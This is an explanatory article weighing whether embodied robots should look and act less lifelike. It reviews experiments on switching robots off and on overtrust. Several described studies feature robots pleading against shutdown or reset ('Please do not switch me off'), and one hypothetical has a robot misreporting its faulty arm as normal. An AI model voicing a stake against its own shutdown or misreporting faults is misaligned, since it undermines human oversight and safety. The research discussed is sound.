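# Should embodied AI be deliberately designed to look and act less alive?

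## What is proposed, and why machines seem alive

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that senses and acts through a physical body. Examples range from robot vacuum cleaners to humanoids that empty the dishwasher. Some of these machines look like tools, but others have eyes, a voice, soft fur or a way of tilting the head, and their owners name them, talk to them and feel sorry for them. A lifelike cue is any feature of a robot's look, movement, voice or speech that leads people to treat it as alive or as having a mind. Designers choose many of these cues, so they could leave them out. Some roboticists and ethicists argue that they should, and the EPSRC, a British research funder, has published principles of robotics under which a robot's machine nature should be transparent.

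Supporters give two main reasons. The first is honesty, because a robot that seems to have feelings misleads people about what it is. The second is safety, because people sometimes have to override a machine (stop, reset, correct or countermand it) and may hesitate if they feel that it is alive. The two reasons don't always apply together, since a design might deceive people without endangering anyone.

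Suppose a family has a home robot that fetches, tidies and chats. Its maker discovers that the arm sometimes closes too hard and asks owners to reset the robot. The reset fixes the fault but also erases everything the robot has learned about the family. An owner who reads the message with the robot nearby may reset it that night, next week or never. The safety argument is about what influences her choice.

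### Four proposals under one name

Making a robot "less alive" could mean at least four things, and a person can accept any one of them while rejecting the rest.

The most visible proposed change is to make machines look less like humans or animals, with no face, fur or human outline. Other proposals are milder. *Social Robots for People Living with Dementia*, a 2025 review, lists features that many of these robots share, including large eyes, rounded faces, oversized heads and baby-like or pet-like sounds. It suggests that makers deliberately keep some machine-like characteristics, which engineers might otherwise see as failures of realism, to break the illusion that the robot is alive.

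Less lifelike movement is harder to achieve. People see even plain geometric shapes on a screen as alive when they move, especially if the shapes avoid obstacles or seek goals, according to the research review in *Measurement instruments for the anthropomorphism, animacy, likeability, perceived intelligence, and perceived safety* (Bartneck, Croft and Kulic, 2009). A home robot that could not do these things would be useless. Its maker can therefore remove ornamental movements, such as an idle sway or a curious head tilt, but must keep the purposeful ones.

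A ban on robots claiming to have feelings would restrict what they say but not how their bodies are designed. A kitchen robot could still tell its owner that a reset takes four minutes and erases its map of the house, but not that it is frightened.

Clear disclosure is the least demanding proposal. The maker states plainly that the robot is a machine, either on the robot, on its packaging or through its voice, and may make everything else about it as lifelike as they like.

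These choices are separate, as a recent attempt to grade them shows. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) sorts machines into four levels. Machines at the first level claim no human qualities. Those at the second have humanlike features but remind users that they are "just a robot", those at the third talk as if they had aims of their own ("I believe in you!"), and those at the fourth claim emotions or a lasting self. Babel and colleagues want the second level to be the standard for most applications, and would permit claims of selfhood only in rare cases, such as talking someone out of suicide. They therefore accept disclosure and a near-ban on claimed feelings, but reject a general requirement that robots look mechanical. Their scheme does not separate how a robot looks from how it moves, though the two raise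 different engineering problems.

### From cue to harm

The safety argument is a causal chain. A lifelike cue leads the owner to attribute life or a mind to the robot. This makes her reluctant to reset it, or makes her trust it more than its reliability warrants, which researchers call overtrust. Either way, she skips or delays the reset, and the robot's arm closes on someone's hand.

Each step needs its own evidence, but people often offer evidence for one step as if it proved the next. To show that a cue produces attributions, an experimenter has to compare robots that differ only in that cue. Many studies instead compare two or three robots that differ in many ways.

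Showing that attribution produces reluctance or overtrust requires evidence that people who see more life in a robot are, for that reason, less willing to override it or quicker to believe it. *Who Sees Human?*, a paper on stable differences in how readily people see humanity in other things, found that these differences predict how much moral care a person extends to an agent and how much trust and responsibility the person places in it. This gives the argument some support, but it compares different people, and a maker needs to know whether changing a robot's design would change how the same person responds to it.

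An owner who feels cruel switching off a robot can still press the button, so only observed behaviour can show whether reluctance leads to missed overrides. The natural test is a switch-off study, an experiment that records whether and how quickly people turn off a robot. It needs a plain machine for comparison, because people also put off resetting ordinary devices such as routers.

Whether a late reset harms anyone depends less on psychology than on engineering, including how often the arm malfunctions, how hard it grips, and whether the maker can disable it remotely. If the maker can, the owner's hesitation does no harm.

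Some invented numbers show how the steps combine. Suppose 1,000 owners receive the message, and the lifelike design leads 300 of them to see feelings in the robot that they would not have seen in a plain model. Suppose one in ten of those 300 delays the reset by a month for that reason, and that during a month the defect injures someone in one household in a hundred. The design then accounts for

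1,000 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.3 injuries.

The argument multiplies several figures together, so it fails if any one of them is zero. If the last figure rose to one in five, as it might for a heavy machine with a bad fault, the same thirty hesitant owners would mean six injuries. The objection to deception does not depend on this calculation, so it would hold even if the result were zero.

### Why people respond to machines as if they were alive

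The multiplication assumes that a cue works by changing what the owner believes about the robot, but it may not. Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, drew on thirty-five studies to argue that people treat computers, television and other media by the same rules they use for real people and places. Their best-known example concerns politeness. People are kinder about a person's work when that person is the one asking. Similarly, participants rated a computer's performance more highly when they answered the questions on that computer than when they answered on a different one.

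The participants did not think computers had feelings. Reeves and Nass found that people respond socially to computers even while believing it unreasonable and denying that they do it. They attribute this to evolution, since for nearly all of human history anything that acted socially was a person, and the brain never needed a way to tell the difference. People can override the response by thinking about it, but this takes effort that they tend not to make when they are tired or busy.

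In *Skal roboten din se ut som et menneske eller en robot?*, Nilsen (2026), who edits a Norwegian technology magazine, gives an everyday example. She saw a news report in which children pointed and laughed at a robot that had stumbled, and she winced as if a crowd had been mocking a person. She writes that she will not let anyone speak rudely to her own home robot when she gets one, though she has no doubt that it will be a machine.

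This is a particular problem for disclosure, because a label corrects a false belief and has little to correct if the social response does not rest on one. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on informed consent to social robots, argues that a robot can instil a false impression even in users who have received clear information about the robot beforehand. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* (Huo, Li and Lin, 2026) offers some experimental support. In the experiment, 536 people in China watched a video of an AI presenter giving advice about sleep, always under an "AI-generated" label. The presenter with more humanlike looks, gestures and wording gave viewers a stronger sense of social presence, so the cues still had an effect under disclosure. But because every viewer saw the label, the experiment doesn't show whether the label changed the size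 of that effect, and results for a presenter on a screen may not apply to a robot in the home.

Support for the media equation has also weakened. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, repeated the politeness experiment step by step. (CASA, for "computers are social actors", is the academic name for the same idea.) The original had ten people in each condition, and the average rating was 5.6 out of ten when people gave it on the same computer and 4.5 when they used a different one. With 132 people, Heyselaar got 5.7 for both. One possible explanation is that people now assume all computers share data, and were polite to both. Heyselaar thinks people respond socially to new technology and do so less as it becomes familiar. She expects the same to happen with robots.

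If she is right, the link between cue and social response will weaken by itself over the years, and limits on design would be a temporary measure. But her result does not show that people have stopped responding to machines with faces and voices, because a desktop computer that shows text and avoids the word "I" is a very weak stimulus. She reports that earlier studies with robots had mixed results.

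Reeves and Nass described a response that everyone has, while Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo asked when people anthropomorphise, or attribute human traits, feelings or intentions to things that are not human. *On seeing human* (2007) traces this tendency to three determinants. The first is elicited agent knowledge. People reason about an unfamiliar thing with whatever knowledge comes most readily to mind, and they know best what it is like to be human. A human shape or voice brings that knowledge to mind. The second is effectance motivation, the wish to understand and predict what is going on, which grows when a thing behaves unpredictably. The third is sociality motivation, the wish for company.

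Only the first of these depends directly on how human the robot looks or sounds. The other two depend a good deal on the situation and the owner, and the reset case involves both. A robot whose arm misbehaves is unpredictable. Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, list malfunctions among the factors that can affect how much people anthropomorphise, so the defect that makes the reset necessary may also make the robot seem more wilful. On company, they cite experiments in which people who felt cut off from others saw more thoughtfulness and sympathy in pets, while reminders of their social ties reduced this tendency. A plain robot could easily seem more alive to a lonely owner than a humanoid would in a house full of children.

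The kind of mind people see also matters. For *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007) collected 2,399 completed online surveys in which people compared thirteen characters, two at a time. The characters included a baby, a dog, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot named Kismet. Each survey asked about one of eighteen mental capacities or one of six personal judgements. The researchers used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying dimensions behind many correlated ratings, and found two. Experience, which covers hunger, fear, pain, joy and similar capacities, accounted for 88 per cent of the variation. Agency, which covers self-control, planning, memory and thought, accounted for 8 per cent.

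Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters it would be more painful to harm, a personal judgement that bears directly on overriding a robot. The answers correlated strongly with perceived experience (0.85) and only weakly with perceived agency (0.26). *Edible agents with perceptible minds*, a study of how people perceive moving food, reports that the robot Kismet was rated below adult humans on both dimensions, with the larger shortfall in experience. The correlations can support the safety argument, since they suggest that people would be more reluctant to reset a robot that whimpers beforehand than one that recites tomorrow's schedule. Reciting the schedule suggests competence and is more likely to encourage overtrust.

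These correlations come from how people compared thirteen characters, including a dog, a fetus and God, and only one of the thirteen was a robot. Applying them to two versions of the same home robot is a guess, though a reasonable one. Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017), in *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, think it premature to conclude from such data that people divide mental life into just two parts. Some evidence does come from studies of robots. *Edible agents with perceptible minds* cites one study in which people attributed more experience to humanlike robots than to mechanical-looking ones, and another in which a robot's behaviour changed how much agency people attributed to it.

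### What the designer puts in and what the observer brings

Much of the literature uses "anthropomorphic" to describe both a robot's human shape and how people perceive the robot. Axelsson and Shevlin (2026), in *Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction*, cite a review that found seven definitions of anthropomorphism in 57 studies. They use "anthropomorphism" only for what users perceive and propose "anthropomimesis" for the human features that developers build in. "Humanlike design" is a plainer name for deliberately using such features.

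Distinguishing the two helps settle who is responsible for the result. If one owner in a thousand thinks of her vacuum cleaner as a friend, Axelsson and Shevlin would attribute that largely to the owner, but they would attribute it to the designer if most buyers of a robot with a pleading face felt pity for it. When users are children or people with cognitive impairments, however, they think the developer may be responsible even if the robot has few human features.

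Phillips and de Visser distinguish four cases, based on whether a robot is designed to be humanlike and whether people attribute human qualities to it. People may attribute such qualities to a humanlike robot, as its maker intended, or they may not, for instance because its cues clash. One suggested form of this failure is the uncanny valley, a supposed dip in liking for near-human robots. People may see a robot without humanlike design as a machine, or they may still read intentions into it. Phillips and de Visser call this last case emergent anthropomorphism, and it limits what any change of design can do. *Who Owns The Robot?* (2025), a study of robots for mental wellbeing, points out that people project onto less humanlike robots too, so a plainer design does not necessarily remove the effect.

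That objection is weaker than it sounds, because the safety argument requires only that people attribute fewer qualities to plain robots, or qualities that matter less. Phillips and de Visser report that people credit robots with feelings and moral understanding based on facial features, and with physical abilities based on arms, legs and hands. If that holds up, the maker of the home robot could remove the face and keep the arms.

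Their scheme fits the safety question badly in one case, Sony's robot dog Aibo. They count it as a case of appropriate non-human interpretation because people treat it as a pet and not as a person. But an owner may still be reluctant to switch off something they see as a pet. The safety argument depends on whether the owner sees something alive, and animal cues can create that impression without any human likeness.

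### Measuring how alive a robot seems

Perceived animacy is how alive an observer judges a robot to be. Researchers usually measure it with one of the five Godspeed questionnaires, which Bartneck and colleagues published in 2009. The other four cover anthropomorphism, likeability, perceived intelligence and perceived safety. For animacy, people rate the robot from 1 to 5 on six pairs of words: dead/alive, stagnant/lively, mechanical/organic, artificial/lifelike, inert/interactive and apathetic/responsive. The score is the average of the six ratings.

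For the safety argument, the separate answers, especially dead/alive, are more useful than the average, which can hide whether someone thinks the robot is alive. Suppose the owner judges her robot entirely dead, mechanical and artificial, and gives it 1 on each of those pairs. It is also quick and attentive, so she gives it 5 for lively, interactive and responsive. Its animacy score is 3, the middle of the scale, although she does not think it is alive at all. A maker could lower that score by making the robot sluggish, which would not make it any safer.

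Bartneck and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial/lifelike pair also appears in the anthropomorphism questionnaire, so the animacy and anthropomorphism scores overlap. They advise using the scores to compare robots, never as absolute values, and they expect the same experiment to give different results in twenty years as people get used to robots. For animacy, they cite a single study, in which the six items had a Cronbach's alpha (the usual measure of how consistently people answer related items) of 0.702, just above the customary minimum of 0.7. According to HRI Scale Database's *Godspeed scale* (2024), an expert review, the developers reported reliability but no test of factor structure (whether the items form the intended groups) or validity (whether they measure what they are meant to measure).

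A higher Godspeed score is fair evidence that one robot seemed livelier to people than another, but poor evidence that anyone believed it was alive. The score also doesn't measure whether people would switch the robot off. Bartneck and colleagues themselves consider watching what people do much more reliable than asking them afterwards.

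## Experiments on switching off a robot

In the usual switch-off study, a participant spends about ten minutes with a small talking robot and is then allowed or told to switch it off. The robot often responds with a plea, a spoken objection to being switched off or reset.

### A game with a robot cat

The design goes back to Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007), in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!* They reasoned that people who had the owner's permission to switch off a robot would hesitate if they saw it as alive, but not if they saw it as a machine. Their robot, iCat, was a cat-like machine 38 centimetres tall, with motors that moved its eyebrows, eyelids and mouth. Each participant spent eight minutes playing Mastermind, a code-breaking game, with iCat as a partner. iCat suggested good moves to some participants and poor ones to others. It was also either agreeable, asking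 politely whether it could make a suggestion, or disagreeable, insisting that it was its turn.

Participants knew from the start that switching iCat off would permanently erase its memory and personality. After the game, the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, and iCat immediately began to beg. The switch was a dial that also controlled the robot's voice, so its speech slowed as participants turned the dial and sped up again if they turned it back. The effect copies the scene in *2001: A Space Odyssey* where an astronaut shuts down the computer HAL. The experimenter gave the instruction once and did not press anyone to follow it.

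Every participant switched iCat off. On average, they took 34.5 seconds when it had been both intelligent and agreeable, 17.7 seconds when it had been only agreeable, 15.3 seconds when it had been only intelligent, and 11.8 seconds when it had been neither. The researchers excluded eleven of their 49 recruits because of a software fault and some procedural errors, which left 38 people in groups of eight or eleven. Times in the slowest group varied so much that one or two very slow participants could have produced a good part of the gap, and the researchers themselves advise great care in interpreting the results.

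The researchers took the longer hesitation as a sign that the intelligent, agreeable robot seemed more alive, reasoning that switching something off would not matter unless it were alive to some degree. However, they never asked participants whether iCat seemed alive. They used hesitation time as both the evidence of perceived life and its supposed effect, so the experiment can't show that perceived life causes hesitation. The results do count against one rival explanation, that people hesitated because they were enjoying the game. Participants enjoyed the game more with the robot that gave poor suggestions, but switched that one off sooner.

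All the participants faced the same cat, the same plea and the same loss of memory, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. In Popular Science's *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, Bartneck comments that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. If so, owners will find it harder to do a factory reset that wipes a home robot's memory than to shut the robot down normally.

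### A plea compared with silence

In *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching*, Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) had Nao, a small humanoid robot, plead with some participants not to switch it off and stay quiet with others. The researchers told the 85 participants, nearly all students, that the study was testing a new algorithm. Each participant planned a week of activities with Nao and then answered its questions about preferences, such as pizza or pasta. An experimenter in another room chose Nao's replies from a script. In the sociable version, Nao joked, said it was looking forward to its birthday and claimed to have eaten a pizza as big as itself. In the machinelike version, it noted each answer and moved on.

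At the end, a voice from a loudspeaker told participants that the data would take a while to save and that they could switch off the robot if they liked. Nao then cried "Please do not switch me off!" to about half of them and added that it was scared of the dark that would follow. It said nothing to the rest.

Of the 43 people who heard a plea, 13 (30 per cent) left the robot on, compared with 1 of the 42 (2 per cent) who did not hear one. The gap is 28 percentage points, though with groups of this size the true gap could plausibly be anywhere between about 13 and 42. Because people were randomly assigned to hear the plea or not, the difference is hard to explain by anything else. The result is therefore the clearest evidence so far that a lifelike cue can stop people from switching a robot off.

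The 14 people who left Nao on gave their reasons in writing, and some gave more than one. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Other reasons had little to do with Nao seeming alive. Three people said the choice was theirs, two wondered whether Nao would keep interacting, and two were afraid of doing something wrong.

The first of those other reasons limits how widely the result applies. Participants who left Nao on were not disobeying anyone or putting anyone in danger. On a five-point scale from "request" to "free choice", participants placed the announcement almost exactly in the middle. An owner who has received a safety notice has a reason to switch the robot off that these students did not have, so 30 per cent is a poor guide to how many owners would ignore the notice.

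The style of the conversation made no significant difference to the choice (p = .240; chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in four). According to the trade site Electronics360, eight of the 13 people who gave in to the plea had the machinelike conversation and five had the sociable one. If a friendly manner protected a robot, more of the 13 should have come from the sociable group, though the numbers are too small to settle the question.

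Unexpectedly, participants who did switch Nao off hesitated longest, for 14.4 seconds on average, when it pleaded after a machinelike conversation. They averaged 6.2 seconds when it pleaded after a sociable conversation, and between four and just over five seconds when it stayed silent after either style. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the outburst clashed with people's impression of a dry, task-minded machine, and that they needed time to make sense of it. People who had already heard about the birthday were used to that sort of remark. The researchers describe the conflict as more cognitive than emotional, and their results give this some support. Participants who liked the robot more felt more stress afterwards, but liking did not account for how long they hesitated.

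They arrived at this explanation after seeing the result, and they had no measure of confusion to check it against. Times in the slowest group also varied enormously, as they had in 2007. Still, if the explanation is right, making a robot plain and businesslike but leaving in one emotional line about being switched off could lead to longer delays than making it chatty throughout.

People with strongly negative attitudes to robots, and people with little enthusiasm for technology, took about as long to switch Nao off whatever it said. Many people also had trouble with the button. Of the 71 who tried to switch Nao off, 35 needed more than one attempt, and eight of those needed at least four. Eleven people needed the experimenter's help. In an emergency, a button that hard to use could easily delay people more than the robot's pleading.

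### When the robot contradicts a human

Őrsi, Kovács and Csukonyi (2024), in *Accepting a robot request contradicting a human instruction*, tested a direct instruction to switch the robot off, without the words "if you like". Before the session, the experimenter told each of 106 students in Hungary to turn Nao off once the task was over. When they moved to do so, it said, "Please, don't turn me off. I'm afraid of the dark." Thirty-five students (33 per cent) did not turn it off.

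The 35 people did something milder than obey a machine over a human, which is how the researchers present the result. The count includes participants who called out that they did not want to turn Nao off and participants who said they did not know what to do. The experimenter, who was behind a partition in the same room, assured them that turning Nao off was safe and would not harm it, and all of them then did so. The plea therefore made a third of the students stop and consult a human. An owner who rings the maker's helpline and then carries out the reset has lost a few minutes. The plea is worrying when the owner has nobody to ask or does not bother to ask.

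Every participant heard the plea, so the experiment can't show how many would have stopped without it. Some might have, since they were interacting with a humanoid robot for the first time, and in a foreign language. In Horstmann's experiment, only one of the 42 people who heard no plea refused, which suggests the number would be small, but that was a different task in a different laboratory.

The Hungarian study mainly tested whether the balance of power between participant and robot affects whether people leave the robot on. Nao had to cross a board of 21 tiles. In one group the participant was its superior and allowed or forbade each step. In another the two were equals, and each crossed a board while controlling the other's moves. In the third, neither controlled the other, and the participant only described a route to the robot. The researchers expected equals to leave Nao on more often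 than superiors, but they found no significant difference. At first, 34 per cent of the equals, 29 per cent of the superiors and 36 per cent of those who only described a route left it on.

Participants' roles made a difference only to how long they took to respond. Superiors dismissed the plea faster, but those who gave in took longer to do so. *Certain psychological aspects of human-robot interactions*, a doctoral thesis on the same experiment (Őrsi, 2024), reports average pauses ranging from 8.8 seconds in the fastest group to 45.2 seconds in the slowest. The researchers interpret this to mean that people in charge find it hardest to accept that a robot could direct them. Owners are normally in charge of their robots, so most might dismiss a plea quickly while a minority hesitate for much longer.

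The evidence that positive attitudes made people more likely to leave Nao on is weaker than the paper's summary implies. A direct comparison found no difference in negative attitudes between those who switched it off and those who did not (p = .388). An association appeared only in a statistical model that the researchers reached by dropping variables from a larger one that did not fit. In that model, each extra point of negative attitude multiplied the odds of switching off by 1.67. People who reported more tension after the plea were more likely to leave the robot on, but they answered the tension questionnaire afterwards. Its questions included whether it had been hard to decide whom to listen to, so the tension score partly measures the same hesitation.

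In the thesis, Őrsi goes further, concluding that about a third of people will obey an unexpected request from a humanoid "regardless of context". Three versions of a short task, with one robot, one laboratory and one age group, cannot establish that. The Hungarian figure is strikingly close to Horstmann's 30 per cent, but it counts people who paused and then complied, while the German one counts people who left the robot on when they were free to.

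Spatola (2019), in *Switch off a Robot, Switch off a Mind?*, also set a human request against Nao's protest, and asked participants what they believed about minds in general. Őrsi and colleagues report that people who think of mind and body as separate had more negative attitudes to robots and were more likely to switch Nao off. People who think of the mind as a kind of computation, which a machine might in principle carry out, were less likely to do so. Spatola gave no raw counts, so we can't tell whether a third of those participants gave in too. Such beliefs may also be hard to change. In a pilot survey of 66 people, Thellman et al. (2026) found that most views on whether robots' mental states are real did not change when people were asked to reflect on them. If owners' beliefs about minds affect whether they switch a robot off, designers can't control that part of the problem.

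### Hesitating and refusing

Hesitation and refusal are different failures, and which one matters depends on the kind of override. A ten-second delay matters when a robot's arm has closed on someone's hand, but not when the maker wants a reset by the weekend and only needs the owner to do it eventually. The 2007 experiment, in which everyone complied, is therefore relevant to emergencies but has almost no bearing on resets. Őrsi also relates the pauses in the Hungarian study to emergencies, advising designers to avoid robot behaviour that could make people freeze while doing dangerous work.

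That advice is sensible, but the pauses were recorded in calm rooms where nothing was at stake. They also have many causes besides a sense that the robot is alive. Riddoch and Cross (2021), in *Hit the Robot on the Head With This Mallet*, asked people about those causes. Their 65 participants, aged 18 to 83, spent about ten minutes with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall. The experimenter then handed each of them a metal mallet and told them to hit the robot hard on the head once. As soon as they stood up to do it, the experimenter stopped them and began an interview.

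Thirty people said they paused to take in a sudden and peculiar instruction. Twenty-five mentioned the cost of the robot, and 18 had been thinking about the mallet, which several had expected to be plastic. People also showed concern for the robot. Thirty-three spoke of it as a social presence or as having a gender, emotions or the ability to feel pain, and 16 felt some connection with it. Timing the pause does not separate these reasons. Riddoch and Cross also report that Bartneck, in a later paper, acknowledged that his interpretation of hesitation had no empirical basis and said he had offered it to stimulate discussion.

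Worries about cost and waste should influence people less when they are asked to switch a robot off than when they are asked to break an expensive one. Confusion could influence them just as much, and Horstmann and colleagues use it to explain the longest delays in their study.

Only three of the 65 participants refused outright, but 37 said that they had not wanted to hit Pepper and had agreed because the experiment seemed to require it. One added that they would have refused if a friend had asked at home. High rates of compliance in laboratories are therefore less reassuring than they might seem. An experimenter's authority can lead people to do things they would be too reluctant to do at home, where the instruction comes in a company's email and nobody is watching. On the other hand, nobody at home asks people to do something as pointless as hitting a working robot, and a good reason may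 persuade people there as authority does in the laboratory.

### Robots described as having feelings

Another kind of experiment asks people to imagine a robot. In *Saving the robot or the human?*, Nijssen, Müller and colleagues (2019) gave adults a moral dilemma in which they had to say whether they would put one individual, in some versions a robot, at risk to save a group of injured people (LMU, *Robot saved, people take the hit*). Participants were less likely to sacrifice the robot for a group of strangers when the researchers presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, pain and emotions, according to *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), a press release from Nijssen's university. The NESS (2019), a science blog, adds that describing the robot as having feelings had a larger effect than describing it as having agency.

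That fits the pattern Gray and colleagues found when they asked which of two characters it would be more painful to harm. Here, however, the researchers changed the description themselves, so the result is stronger evidence about cause. This reluctance is also the most troubling kind, since injured people would suffer for it. But the participants only chose on paper between imaginary victims, which is very different from pressing a switch, and those who were "less likely" to sacrifice a feeling robot may still have sacrificed it most of the time.

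In Nijssen's wider research, the effect of a robot's looks varied. In *A ‘sweet’ robot?*, an IO+ article on that work, Nijssen reports that adults tended to save a robot that looked human, but that they distrusted a human-looking robot when their own life needed saving. In other experiments, children shared more stickers with a robot they thought was behaving like a human, whatever it looked like.

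Harming a robot can make it seem more able to suffer. Wieringa, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Robots are both anthropomorphized and dehumanized when harmed intentionally*, ran two online experiments in which 429 and 677 people read about a robot called George. Those who read that a scientist regularly stabbed its sensors with a scalpel thought George was more capable of feeling pain than those who read that the scientist oiled its circuits. The researchers expected this effect to be stronger when the text described George as able to detect and show emotions, but found no evidence that it was.

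The description alone did lead people to see more capacity to feel in the robot. In a pretest, they rated the emotional version of George at 3.3 out of 7 on this measure, still below the middle of the scale, and the unemotional version at 1.5. It is doubtful that a reset would make a robot seem like a victim the way a scalpel does. Wieringa and colleagues point out that unintentional harm lacks this effect, and an owner who follows a safety notice does not intend any harm.

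### A faulty home robot with three faces

In *When a feature becomes a bug*, published in November 2026, Hromatko, Tonković and colleagues gave 519 people, recruited online and aged from 16 to 75, almost exactly the choice facing the owner of the home robot with the faulty arm. Each participant read that the maker of their personal home robot had found a manufacturing defect and was urgently asking for a factory reset, which would delete everything the robot remembered. The defect might cause only small errors, or it might endanger members of the household. The robot pleaded with the participant not to go ahead, and appealed to the experiences they had shared.

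Alongside the story, each participant saw one of six pictures of the robot's face. The researchers had chosen these from a larger set after 100 other people judged how human and how eerie each face looked. The pictures showed a male and a female face, each in three versions: fully human, ambiguous enough that people took it for human about half the time, and plainly robotic, with metal parts, lights and sensors. Participants then rated, on sliders from 0 to 10, how certain they were that they would deactivate the robot and how uncomfortable doing so would make them. Afterwards they filled in three questionnaires. One measured their general tendency to anthropomorphise, with questions such as how far the ocean has consciousness or cows have intentions. The others measured empathy and "systemizing", a taste for working out how things are built and organised.

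The robot's face made no significant difference to whether people said they would deactivate it (p = .241). The published analysis implies that the average answers for the three faces were within about half a point of one another on the ten-point slider. With roughly 165 people per face, the experiment would probably have detected a gap of 0.8 points between any two faces. Appearance could therefore still have a small effect on people's stated willingness to deactivate a robot, but a large effect is unlikely, at least for pictures like these.

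People with a stronger tendency to anthropomorphise were less willing to switch off the robot. Each extra point on the ten-point questionnaire went with 0.32 points less willingness on the slider. This tendency accounted for 4 per cent of the variation that the other factors left unexplained, while the robot's face accounted for 0.6 per cent. Keen systemizers were more willing to switch off the robot. Women were more willing than men, although they did not expect to feel any less uncomfortable about it.

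People who scored higher on empathy expected more discomfort but were no less willing to go ahead. This supports the distinction between feeling bad about an override and failing to carry it out. The two are related, since people who expected more discomfort were generally less willing, but many evidently expected to feel bad and do it anyway.

Appearance did affect discomfort somewhat, in combination with the robot's apparent sex. Both men and women expected to feel worst about deactivating the male robot with the fully human face. The researchers had not predicted this, and they based all six pictures on only one male and one female face, so the effect may apply to men's faces in general or only to that one.

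Hromatko and colleagues conclude that people's own characteristics can matter more than the robot's appearance. The data fit that conclusion, but there are several reasons to be cautious about it. One is that most people were already very willing to switch the robot off. The paper does not give the average, but it can be calculated from the analysis table as a little above 8 out of 10. When answers are already near the top of the scale, a more robotic face can't raise them much, so a real effect can go unnoticed.

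A bigger problem is that all 519 participants read that the robot was begging and that it remembered their time together. A change in a photograph may matter very little next to that. The experiment shows that a robotic face does little to cancel the effect of a pleading voice and a shared past. It can't show what happens when a robot with a human face says nothing, which is the case that matters for a proposal to change only how robots look. Because every participant read the plea, the experiment also can't measure the effect of the plea itself.

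The researchers also caution that even their most robotic face may look quite unlike real humanoid and social robots. No participant saw a robot without a face, such as a box on wheels or a bare arm, which a maker might build if it took seriously the advice to make machines less lifelike. The pictures were also still, so they left out movement.

The finding about anthropomorphism, like those in *Who Sees Human?*, comes from comparing different people, so some other difference between them may explain their answers. Participants also filled in the questionnaire after reading about a robot that begged, which may have affected their answers about computers and cows.

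### What robots say and how they look

These experiments support the safety argument against pleas much better than the one against lifelike design in general. Horstmann and colleagues showed that pleas can change what people do, using a real robot and a comparison group in which the robot did not plead. Earlier experiments point the same way. Briggs and Scheutz found in *Investigating the effects of robotic displays of protest and distress* that a robot's spoken protests and shows of distress could alter how people behaved towards it. A maker can leave out pleas without changing the robot's body, which is why some people propose banning only pleas.

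The same experiments give little support for changing a robot's appearance, and other research suggests a possible reason. Horstmann and colleagues cite Bartneck, Kanda and colleagues, who compared iCat with a robot of a different build, for the view that a robot's behaviour matters more than its body in making it seem alive. Kuster et al., in *I saw it on YouTube*, showed 160 people videos of Boston Dynamics robots and a Roomba vacuum cleaner, and similarly concluded that unexpectedly humanlike abilities may be a stronger cue to a mind than looks are, although looks may attract more compassion. Even a machine with no face can provoke a reaction when it is switched off. Oberlender and Erel (2025), in *It was Tragic*, found that most people who saw an industrial arm go abruptly limp described it as dying.

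Appearance has not been tested as well as pleas have, so this does not prove that appearance is harmless. Some of the evidence about pleas comes from people who had a real robot and a real button in front of them, while the main evidence about appearance comes from people who looked at photographs and predicted what they would do. A fairer experiment would put plain and humanlike robots in the same room, have half of each kind plead, and give people a safety reason to switch them off. Horstmann and colleagues suggested repeating their experiment with robots that looked more or less human.

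The experiments also did not test long relationships with a robot. Participants in the laboratory had known their robot for a few minutes, and those in the 2026 experiment had to imagine a shared history. After two years with a real robot, an owner might find a plea much harder to ignore, or she might have heard it so often that she no longer notices it, as Heyselaar's account of fading social responses would predict. Nearly all the participants in the laboratory switch-off studies were students or other people connected with a university, so older owners, children and people with dementia are missing from the evidence.

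Above all, the students in Horstmann's experiment could leave the robot on at no risk to anyone. If the 28-point gap found there held for owners who had received a safety notice, a robot that pleaded would leave 280 more of the 1,000 owners with a faulty arm in the house, far more than the thirty in the invented example. But when Hromatko and colleagues told people that a defect might endanger their household, the typical answer was close to certainty that they would go ahead, whether or not the robot pleaded. People may overstate their resolve in a questionnaire, and the number of owners who would really give in probably lies somewhere between those two results, though no experiment has yet measured it.

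## Trust and attachment as reasons not to intervene

An owner may leave a faulty robot running because she trusts it or is attached to it, even if she doesn't pity it. If she assumes it knows better than she does, she may believe its report that its arm is working normally and ignore the maker's message. Or she may not want to lose a robot she has lived with for two years. Overtrust can arise within five minutes of meeting a robot, while attachment usually takes months to form. Both can occur even if the robot says nothing about being switched off.

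### Following a robot through smoke

The best-known evidence of overtrust in robots comes from a staged fire. In *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (Robinette, Li and colleagues, 2016), a robot guided each of 26 participants to a conference room. With half of them, it performed badly on the way, for instance by going into the wrong room and circling twice. Once the conference room door was closed, the researchers filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. Participants opened the door to find the robot in the smoke, directing them to an exit at the back of the building. All 26 followed it instead of leaving through the doorway they had come in by, which had exit signs.

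The researchers also tried worse failures. Georgia Tech's account of the project, *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?*, reports 42 volunteers in all. With several of them, the robot stopped moving before the fire and an experimenter said it had broken down. In another version, it directed people during the fire towards a dark room blocked by furniture. Participants questioned the robot only when it made obvious mistakes during the emergency, and even then some went where it pointed.

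This surprised the researchers, because people in earlier computer simulations had not trusted a robot that had made mistakes. They suggest that the robot became an authority figure under the time pressure of an emergency. A later paper, *The Development of Overtrust*, proposes that danger may increase trust, partly because following a robot lets people hand over responsibility for the choice. If so, overtrust would be strongest in emergencies, when overriding the robot matters most.

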